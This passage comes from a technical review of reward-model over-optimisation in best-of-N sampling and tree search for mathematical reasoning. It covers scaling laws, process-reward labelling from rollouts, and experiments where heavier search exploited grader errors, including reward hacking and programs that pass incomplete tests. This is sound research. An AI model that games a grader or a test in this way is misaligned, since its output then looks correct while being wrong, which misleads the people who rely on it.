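This turning point is very sensitive to the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, N* is about 90. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, N* is about 66 million, which is too large for anyone to see the fall in practice.

Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to the solutions that Brown and colleagues had collected, 10,000 for each problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more widely spread scores, so the conditions that make accuracy fall as N grows are common in practice. They also tested a rule that estimates the score distributions of correct and wrong answers from the scores alone and stops sampling once N passes the estimated N*. With the reward model most prone to this fall, the rule raised accuracy on the data where best-of-N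 declined, but it did not help where more samples kept improving the result. The study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is wrong.

### Laws of over-optimisation

To trace such a curve for tasks without a checkable answer, researchers need the true reward at every point, and human judgements are too expensive to collect on that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of human judges. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. They then optimised responses for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. The prompts were general instructions, not mathematics problems.

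They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from the optimised system, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. For best-of-n it is

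KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has rank u with density n·u^(n−1). This density is also the factor by which selection has changed the response's probability. The average of its logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u for the best of n is −1/n. The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 at n = 10 to 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

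With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gain R in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement slows. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The decline is very slow when measured in samples. If the gain peaks at n = 100, it falls to zero only at about n = 5 million, whereas in the worked example above it does so at about N = 160.

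Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails near the start.

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores and less over-optimisation, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same data four times had no effect, while four times as much new data made a substantial difference. A larger response-writing model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

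Gao and colleagues considered two main explanations for the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is random error. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of any increase in the proxy is noise. When the reward and noise have equal variances, half of the increase is real. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy, but this kind of error can't make it fall. They attributed the fall to the second explanation, which is that the proxy is scoring responses unlike those it was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

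The experiment did not measure the gold model's errors or any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also left beam search for future work, and later studies measured over-optimisation in tree search.

The same hump appears when there is no separate proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters directly on human preferences between summaries and used GPT-4 to judge the results. When they let the models move far from their starting point, performance was often best after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the hump is better established than its exact equation.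 *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also offers only a tentative fit, relating the best gold rating to the sizes of the grader and the model it grades. The fit has six coefficients and is based on only 16 configurations, and the paper does not call it a universal law.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026 from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons in the training data, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They proved that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

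σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any other responses. The best of m independent normal draws is typically about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so no method of choosing can do much better than that on average, with m = 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also showed that a suitable set of comparisons achieves the bound up to a constant factor.

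K should therefore grow in proportion to log M. For best-of-N, K is close to log N, so the useful number of samples can grow as a power of the amount of data. The gain grows far more slowly, as √(log M), which rises by only 40 percent when M increases from 600 to 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0 percent for a line in log M and 80.3 percent for a line in √M. These results don't clearly favour either logarithmic form, but those for the larger proxies favour √(log M), at least when the comparisons contain no noise.

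The bound predicts that the true reward will level off rather than fall. In the proof that the bound is achievable, each response's proxy score is its average true reward given the comparison data. Selecting for this score can't lower the true reward on average, however strongly the search optimises for it. Limited data therefore explain why the gains stop, but the true reward falls only if the grader also rates some responses higher than its evidence justifies. In the worked example, the 1 percent of wrong paths that receive top scores are overrated in this way. A grader whose scores matched the true probability that a path is sound could still overrate paths on a particular problem, but not on average across problems.

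## Tree search with steps scored by their outcomes, from 2023

Cobbe, Lightman and their colleagues used graders to rank finished solutions, but a tree search also has to score unfinished paths. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao and colleagues had the language model score these paths itself.

One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several first operations, such as 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. It then rates each position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, and the program drops the hopeless positions and extends the promising ones. From 6, 9 and 13, the puzzle can be finished with 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24. The search did much better than majority voting on this task and on two others, creative writing and small crosswords.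 *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes, however, that the search takes a lot of computation.

Positions in the Game of 24 are unusually easy to score because every legal operation is sound, and a scorer only has to judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. For example, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. In a word problem, a step can also be false, and the model may still reach the right answer. Small models are poor judges of such steps. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters that located the first error in faulty solutions only 7 to 16 percent of the time, depending on the problem set. People do better, but their labels are expensive, so researchers turned to labels that require only a known answer and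 more computation.

### Labelling a step by what follows it

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", an idea taken from MCTS.

1. Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH.
2. From the end of each step, another model, the completer, wrote eight continuations to a final answer.
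3. A program compared these eight answers with the published one.
4. The program turned the comparisons into a label for the step.

The fourth stage has two versions. With N continuations that end in answers a₁ to a_N, and a published answer a*,

- hard label = 1 if any aⱼ equals a*, and 0 otherwise
- soft label = (number of aⱼ equal to a*) / N

If three of the eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Shao and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience, since an ordinary language model can learn to predict one of two marker tokens.

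The PRM trained on these labels chose a correct answer on 47.0 percent of 500 MATH problems, given 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model. An outcome-trained grader scored 45.3 percent and majority vote 45.4 percent. Weighting the vote by the PRM's scores gave 48.1 percent. The PRM also did better on MATH than one trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. Shao and colleagues attributed this to having four times as much data, and to the human labels describing solutions by GPT-4, which differed from the solutions being ranked.

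They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human ones 86 percent of the time with four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives. But soft labels moved closer to the human ones as continuations increased.

### Why more continuations can spoil a hard label

Suppose a faulty step still leads to the right answer in 5 percent of continuations. All k continuations fail with probability 0.95^k, so the step gets the hard label 1 with probability 1 − 0.95^k. Step C in the garden example is sound but leads to 48 in only 30 percent of continuations, because the model tends to leave out the second triangle. It gets the hard label 1 with probability 1 − 0.7^k.

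| Continuations (k) | Faulty step labelled 1 | Sound step C labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 4 | 19% | 76% |
| 6 | 26% | 88% |
| 16 | 56% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 96% | almost 100% |

A single continuation misses most sound steps like C. The gap between the columns is widest at six continuations, at 62 points. As a search tries more continuations, finding a successful one becomes weaker evidence that the step is sound. At 64, the two steps nearly always get the same label, so the label gives almost no information about which step is faulty.

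More continuations reduce only the random error in the soft label. Its expected value is 0.05 for the faulty step and 0.30 for C, whatever k is. With four continuations, the standard deviations are 0.11 and 0.23, so the two steps are easy to confuse. With 64, the standard deviations fall to 0.03 and 0.06.

The soft label averages over the continuations, so it estimates how often the model reaches the right answer from this point, which is one of the three meanings of reliability set out earlier. The hard label depends only on the best continuation, so a positive label shows only that this model can still reach the answer. That is all that matters in the Game of 24. In a word problem, a positive hard label is evidence of a sound step only to the extent that the model can't recover from errors.

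Averaging doesn't measure soundness either. Step B, which gives the garden's perimeter as its area, has a soft label of 1. A sound step in a problem that the model rarely solves may have a soft label of 0.05, the same as the faulty step above, and sampling more continuations won't distinguish them.

Which of the two is more useful depends on what the score is for. A search that can check its answers needs only one success, so it can keep a step even if few of its continuations succeed, while a model that must answer once, without a check, needs steps with a high average success rate.

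### How rStar-Math chose its training paths

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the average in a full tree search and trained a model on the results. They ran MCTS on 747,000 problems with known answers, usually with 16 rollouts each. A rollout counted as 1 if it ended in the right answer and −1 if it didn't, so a step with 12 successes in 16 rollouts has an average result, Q, of (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. ReST-MCTS*, a search from 2024, also took account of the distance left to the answer.

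Q is the soft label on a scale from −1 to 1, except that the soft label uses independent continuations, which sample a step's future evenly, while MCTS sends more rollouts into branches that have already done well. As the search goes on, a step's average drifts towards the value of its best continuation. A faulty step with a 5 percent success rate would start at a Q of about −0.9. If the search then finds a next step that corrects the error, it will keep returning to that next step, and the faulty step's Q will rise.

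Guan and colleagues also had the model write each step as Python code with an explanatory comment, and they discarded any step whose code failed to run together with the code from the earlier steps. This filter would not catch step B, because `area = 4 + 4 + 4 + 4` runs without error.

For each problem, they then kept the two right-answer paths with the highest average Q. In the garden example, every continuation of A and B succeeds, so these two paths have the highest averages. The sound path through C has a lower average because its first step often leads to 24, so they would keep the unsound path through B instead.

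On real problems the selection still seems to have helped. Guan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of paths and tested it with a single attempt per problem:

| Two right-answer paths per problem, chosen | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 72.4% | 10.0% | 41.0% |
| by an outcome-trained grader | 73.4% | 13.3% | 44.7% |
| from the tree search, by average Q | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% |

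AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, has only 30 problems, so the scores in its column represent just three, four and eight solved problems. The tree search also supplied solutions to harder problems than the other methods did, so the gains can't all be due to the selection rule. The tests count only final answers and don't measure how many of the chosen paths were sound.

The solution paths found for the hardest problems are the most doubtful. When 16 rollouts found no solution, Guan and colleagues ran 64 more and, if necessary, 128. This helped raise the share of olympiad-level problems with a path to the right answer from 62 to 81 percent. But Brown and colleagues had found unsound reasoning mainly on problems that a model rarely solves, and Guan and colleagues' model had already failed these problems 16 times. Guan and colleagues stopped after they inspected 20 of the remaining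 unsolved problems and found that 19 had wrong published answers. Stopping there was sensible because only an unsound path can reach a wrong published answer, and enough rollouts will eventually produce one.

Guan and colleagues didn't trust Q as an exact score, so they used it only to pick pairs of steps for training the grader that guided later searches. Among candidate next steps that shared the same beginning, they took the two with the highest Q and the two with the lowest. They required the high-Q steps to lead to right answers and the low-Q steps to lead to wrong ones, and trained the grader to rank the high-Q steps above the low-Q steps. The final system scored 89.4 percent on MATH and 65.3 percent on Olympiad Bench with this grader, compared with 88.2 and 62.9 percent with a grader trained to predict Q directly. Ranking reduces the effect of random error in Q, but it doesn't help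 when Q is high for the wrong reason, as it is for B.

### Measuring the noise

ProcessBench tests how well a grader recognises faulty steps. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, in which experts marked the first error, if any. The grader has to locate that error or accept the solution as sound. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a grader that accepts everything scores 0.

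Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. One source was rollouts, which gave hard labels based on eight continuations. Another was a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the steps and judged them directly.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best-of-8 |
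|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two measures rank the label sources in opposite orders. A developer who looked only at final answers would choose rollout labels, which produced the grader that was worst at finding errors. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote, at 66.2 percent, beat all three graders, but the reversal has a plausible cause. Best-of-8 gives full credit for an unsound path with the right answer, so a grader that rejects such paths doesn't raise its score by doing so and may lower it. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a grader trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8 percent of cases on average, compared with 38.2 percent for one trained on human labels.

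Zhang and colleagues also explain why graders trained on rollouts often work best when only the last step's score counts, as Snell and colleagues had found. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects the whole path, and multiplying the scores counts the same chance several times. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense when each score is the probability that its own step is correct.

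One of their experiments goes against the calculation above. They varied how many of a step's eight continuations had to succeed for the step to count as correct. Requiring only one success gave the best grader on both measures, and performance fell as the required number rose. A stricter rule rejects more faulty steps but also more sound ones. For a sound step in a hard problem, from which one continuation in ten succeeds, requiring two successes instead of one lowers the chance of a positive label from 57 to 19 percent. With only eight continuations, rejecting sound steps like this apparently did more harm than accepting faulty ones. Soft labels did not prove better in practice either. Shao and colleagues saw no real difference between graders trained on soft and hard labels, and Zhang and colleagues got better results from hard labels once they had cleaned the data. The risk shown in the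 calculation applies to searches that run many more continuations per step.

### Filtering with a second opinion

Zhang and colleagues cleaned their data by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. They kept about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions. A grader trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions, their final 7-billion-parameter grader reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge.

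*Dyve* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea with a different judge, which removed about half of the noisy rollouts. F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose from 34.7 to 56.0 for a 14-billion-parameter grader. Relying on a judge limits the method to what the judge can recognise, and loses some of the independence that made rollout labels attractive. But judges and rollouts fail in different ways. A judge may accept a plausible but false claim from which no continuation recovers, and a rollout may succeed from a claim that a judge would reject.

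### Allowing for the completer's strengths and weaknesses

Ding and colleagues tried to clean rollout labels without a stronger judge. In their terms, a completer underestimates a solution when it fails from a sound step, which makes the first error seem to come too early, and overestimates it when it recovers from a faulty step, which makes the error seem to come too late or not at all. On ProcessBench, hard labels from eight continuations misplaced or missed the first error, or reported one that didn't exist, in 51.8 percent of solutions with one completer and 56.2 percent with another.

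Underestimation occurred mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved from scratch. Ding and colleagues therefore used only problems that it solved often. They accepted its right-answer solutions to those problems as sound and ran continuations only for the wrong-answer ones. Because completers tended to place the error slightly too late, they also gave soft labels to the steps just before the apparent error. These labels take the completer's ability into account:

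label = min( c / s, 1 )

Here c is the share of continuations from the step that succeed, and s is the share of attempts from scratch that succeed. If a completer solves a problem 80 percent of the time from scratch but only 40 percent of the time after a certain step, the label is 0.5, because the step has halved its chances.

This method reduced the noise from 51.8 to 29.4 percent for the first completer and from 56.2 to 19.1 percent for the second. The paper's most prominent result, a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, compares the trained grader with the same model before any training as a grader, so it measures much more than the benefit of cleaning. A fairer comparison used 100,000 solutions with and without cleaning, both combined with a strong judge's labels, and found that cleaning raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8.

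Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find errors in solutions with right answers, because it assumes there are none. In a small check of 60 errors, their grader caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes but only 10 of 20 misunderstood concepts (such as using a perimeter as an area) and 9 of 20 logical errors.

### Steps that a later step corrects

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses overestimation. In one example, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly finds 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A grader trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. A continuation from such a step can still reach the right answer by going back and factoring 481, and the hard label then marks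 the false step as correct.

Their remedy is to have a language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure for a step if it succeeded by explicitly revising that step. Trained on the corrected labels, the grader gave the claim about 481 a score of 42.6, and its F1 on ProcessBench was 44.3 instead of 30.4. The check looks for explicit revisions, so a continuation may still count as a success if it ignores the false claim or makes a second mistake that cancels it.

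Xie and colleagues then used the grader to revise its own training labels. In each of three rounds, they replaced labels that differed strongly from the grader's scores with those scores, then retrained the grader. They lowered the threshold for a strong difference each round. F1 rose further, to 57.4. This could entrench a grader's early mistakes, much as semantic parsers entrenched spurious programs, but the grader showed a net improvement when measured against the human labels in ProcessBench. The benefit for choosing answers was smaller. In best-of-8 with a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 75.9 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for majority vote.

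It's unclear whether a stronger completer gives better labels. Shao and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels on grade-school problems. In tests by Xie and colleagues, hard labels from general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters agreed with human labels 61 to 63 percent of the time, while those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed 65.5 percent of the time. The models differ in training as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength. A stronger completer could give better or worse labels, because it fails less often from sound steps but also recovers more often from faulty ones.

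### Learning from the weakest step

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026), Jia, Fang and colleagues did without continuations. They assume that a path ends in a wrong answer exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. After each step t, their grader estimates the probability p_t that the path so far contains an error. A formula combines these estimates into one for the whole path, and training adjusts the grader until the combined estimate predicts whether the final answer is wrong.

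The obvious formula is the maximum, since a path is as bad as its worst step. When Jia and colleagues tried it, the grader learned to judge only the complete path and gave meaningless scores to everything before. They used a weighted average instead:

P(error) = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ e^(p_j/α)

Steps that look worse get more weight, and a smaller α increases the difference. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37, while the formula gives 0.90 with α = 0.1 and 0.52 with α = 1. Jia and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments. At that value, no step can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the score is closer to an average than the title suggests. Their proof that the method can recover the correct step labels requires a small enough α.

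In the garden example, this approach scores C more fairly than rollouts do. C begins one path to 48 and one to 24, but the step 8 × 3 = 24 occurs only in the wrong path, so the grader can learn to attribute most of the error to that step. The approach does not catch the error in B. Every path through B ends in the right answer, so training teaches the grader that B contains no error. Jia and colleagues concede that right answers from flawed reasoning break their assumption.

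With a 7-billion-parameter grader, F1 on ProcessBench was 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best of five other methods that also learn from final answers. With a 3-billion-parameter grader, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. However, α was chosen on the MATH part of the same benchmark, and excluding that part reduces the larger grader's lead over the same method from 2.1 points to 1.0. In this comparison, SCAN scored 29.1 and Math-Shepherd's method 27.8, so the gains from cleaning rollout labels may depend heavily on the data.

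Another of their experiments used the human-labelled solutions of Lightman and colleagues, and counted a path as wrong if people had marked any of its steps wrong, regardless of its final answer. With α = 0.2, a grader trained only on these whole-path labels came close to one trained on every step label. A grader can apparently infer most of the step labels from whole-path labels when those are correct.

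## Experiments in which more search gave worse results, 2024 to 2026

In most of the tests described so far, graders had to find errors or choose among a few finished solutions. A tree search depends more on its grader, because the grader scores every step and the search discards whatever scores low. From 2024 on, several groups ran such searches with larger budgets and found that the results stopped improving or got worse.

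### Beam search with a trained grader

Snell and colleagues compared three search methods on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 samples per problem. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than best-of-N at large budgets. Lookahead search generally did worst of the three at the same budget.

The solutions that the searches found suggest why. Some ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues scored a path by its last step alone, so the PRM itself must have rated some abrupt solutions highly. The cause can't have been multiplying probabilities, which made translation systems favour short outputs. Snell and colleagues had also trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' human labels of GPT-4's solutions. It failed on text unlike its training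 data, and even best-of-N was enough to exploit it on solutions by their own model, PaLM 2.

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N, and on level 5 no method made much progress. They suggest that the grader is mostly right on easy problems, so a stronger search mainly amplifies its errors, whereas on harder problems the model seldom writes a correct solution without guidance from search. Choosing the method by difficulty roughly matched the performance of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples.

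They also count the poor results of lookahead search, the strongest optimiser of the three, as a sign of over-optimisation. This evidence is weaker because looking three steps ahead uses four samples where plain beam search uses one. A budget of 256 samples therefore allows only 64 candidates, and the poor results may come from this reduction rather than from exploitation of the PRM.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) connects the decline to a bias that Thrun and Schwartz identified in 1993: the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose several next steps are equally good and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top score will exceed the true value by an average of 0.14 with 8 candidates and 0.25 with 100. Best-of-N selects for such errors once, at the end, while beam search does so at every step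 and builds on each choice.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a simpler procedure, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They used the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and a larger, hidden test set to show which of the passing programs were right. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect program converted fractions to whole numbers but still passed, because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

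A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were false positives, which limits the accuracy these models can reach through repeated attempts. If only 80 percent of a weak model's passing programs are correct, more attempts won't let it match a stronger model that is correct 85 percent of the time on its first attempt.

The share of returned programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later passes come from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Suppose, for example, that half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, 90 percent of attempts are correct and 1 percent are wrong but pass. On hard tasks, 1 percent are correct and 2 percent are wrong but pass. Then 3 percent of the returned programs are wrong with one attempt per task, and 33 percent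 are wrong with up to 100 attempts.

The number of correct programs still rises throughout, so extra attempts do harm only if wrong programs do. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When they set the harm lower, the limit varied a good deal between model families, for reasons they could not identify. They did not test tree search, but their argument about the ceiling applies to other tasks in which an imperfect check decides when to stop sampling.

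### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's account of two early attempts that failed. DeepSeek dropped process reward models because it found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. It also wrote that scoring steps with a trained model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that the scoring model would have to be retrained. It dropped Monte Carlo tree search over tokens partly because the value model that guides the search was hard to train, which kept the language model from improving through its own searches.

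Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek's researchers explain that value models struggle with long reasoning because the reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. A partial path is therefore a poor predictor of the final result.

For mathematics, DeepSeek gave a reward of 1 to a final answer that matched the published one and 0 to any other. It excluded proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. This method has no trained grader to exploit, but path B in the garden example still receives a reward of 1.

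This is one company's experience with training, and it doesn't show that tree search fails when a finished model answers questions. In the same month, Guan and colleagues reported good results from training on paths found by MCTS. They worked only on mathematics, searched over whole steps instead of tokens, and used step scores only to rank steps, which avoided some of DeepSeek's difficulties.

### Workable paths that the grader discards

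In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured whether a beam search still contains a correct path when it ends. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve GSM8K and MATH problems. They also trained two kinds of grader, a value model trained on final answers and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels.

Yu and colleagues compared two methods by coverage, averaged over three runs. The first, a beam search, generated eight candidate steps in each round for every path it would keep, and a grader chose which to extend. In the second, the same model generated an equal number of complete paths independently, without a grader.

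With a single path, beam search was well ahead of repeated sampling, by more than 20 points with the PRM on GSM8K. But repeated sampling had overtaken it there by 16 paths, and overtook beam search with the value model on MATH at 4. The next table shows beam search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. The training data for the last two rows excluded the level being tested.

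| Problems | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
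| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The value model's deficit at 32 paths grows with each level. The PRM's deficit is larger at every level, perhaps because its training labels were noisy and incomplete, as Yu and colleagues note.

Snell and colleagues found beam search most useful on fairly hard problems, where this table shows some of the largest deficits. The results are compatible because they scored the answer the program finally chose, while coverage counts a correct answer from any attempt. On a hard problem, 32 independent attempts may include one correct path that no grader would have picked.

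Coverage favours varied samples. Paths in a beam often share their early steps, so one early mistake can affect many of them, while a mistake in an independent path affects only that path. The deficits in the table therefore overstate the harm to a user who needs a single answer and can't check it. In another respect, the comparison favours beam search, which generated eight candidates for every step it kept and still fell behind.

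Yu and colleagues then looked for where failed searches went wrong. They counted a generation failure when the model wrote no workable candidate at some step, and a selection failure when it wrote at least one but the grader discarded every workable one. When the value model kept 8 of 64 candidates, selection failures accounted for 77 to 89 percent of the unsolved problems, depending on the model and problem set. In a separate test of the first step alone, they raised the number of candidates to as many as 256. More problems then had a workable candidate, but the graders' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

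These figures depend on what counts as workable. Yu and colleagues ran 4 rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and counted a candidate as workable if any rollout reached the right answer. This is the hard label described in the previous section, and it has the same weaknesses.

The rule can also count chance results as grader errors. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally good and each rollout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With 16 rollouts per candidate, there is a 52 percent chance that none of the 8 kept candidates will count as workable while at least one of the 56 discarded ones will. The analysis would then record a selection failure even though the grader had no better choice. The true share of failures caused by the grader is therefore uncertain, especially for problems the model almost never solves.

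One of their attempted remedies gives separate evidence against the grader. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scored candidates, they drew eight at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores and a temperature. At a temperature of 10, if scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scored candidate is at most 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest. This nearly random sampling kept a workable path more often than the grader's top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on each of the two levels left out of training. The grader was clearly useful for picking one path, but the eight it scored highest were a poor set. Variety alone may explain part of the gain, since eight random candidates are less likely to share the same flaw. The test covered only single rounds, so it doesn't show how much a whole search would gain.

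### Scores far from the final answer

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested tree search with a stronger grader, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained on filtered labels. A mathematics model of the same size wrote the solutions. Average accuracy over 23 problem sets was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
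|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 paths | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among 8 paths | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| Coverage of 8 paths | 79.8% |

The differences in results between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS are not statistically significant, so the extra computation in the tree searches had no clear benefit here. The tree searches generated considerably more text than best-of-8, although their final solutions had fewer steps. The experiment used too few paths to show much about very large budgets.

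Best-first search always extends the unfinished path with the highest score and stops as soon as one path is complete, so it depends most directly on the scores of unfinished paths, which were less informative than those of finished paths. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. MCTS used only the scores of finished paths, which may explain why it had the best average rank among the tree searches.

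Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect grader, because early in a solution the outcome still depends on steps that the model has yet to write. Cinquin and colleagues also found that, at most distances from the answer, the correlation was clearly higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the PRM's training problems, than on the other problem sets. This difference is better evidence of a fault in the grader than the drop is.

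These experiments used one model with one grader, and results may differ for other pairs. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that the best way to use a compute budget depends on the reward model as well as on the problem and the language model, because the reward also determines which paths the language model writes in a tree search.

### Easy questions, rare answers and varied samples

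In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied when reward models choose badly. They paired the language models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with an outcome reward model and a process reward model, and tested them mainly on the MATH benchmark.

Choosing the answer by reward did worse than a majority vote on easy questions but better on hard ones, and the loss on easy questions occurred whether the paths came from best-of-N or from MCTS. The majority answer to an easy question is usually right, so choosing by reward has more chances to replace a right answer than to fix a wrong one.

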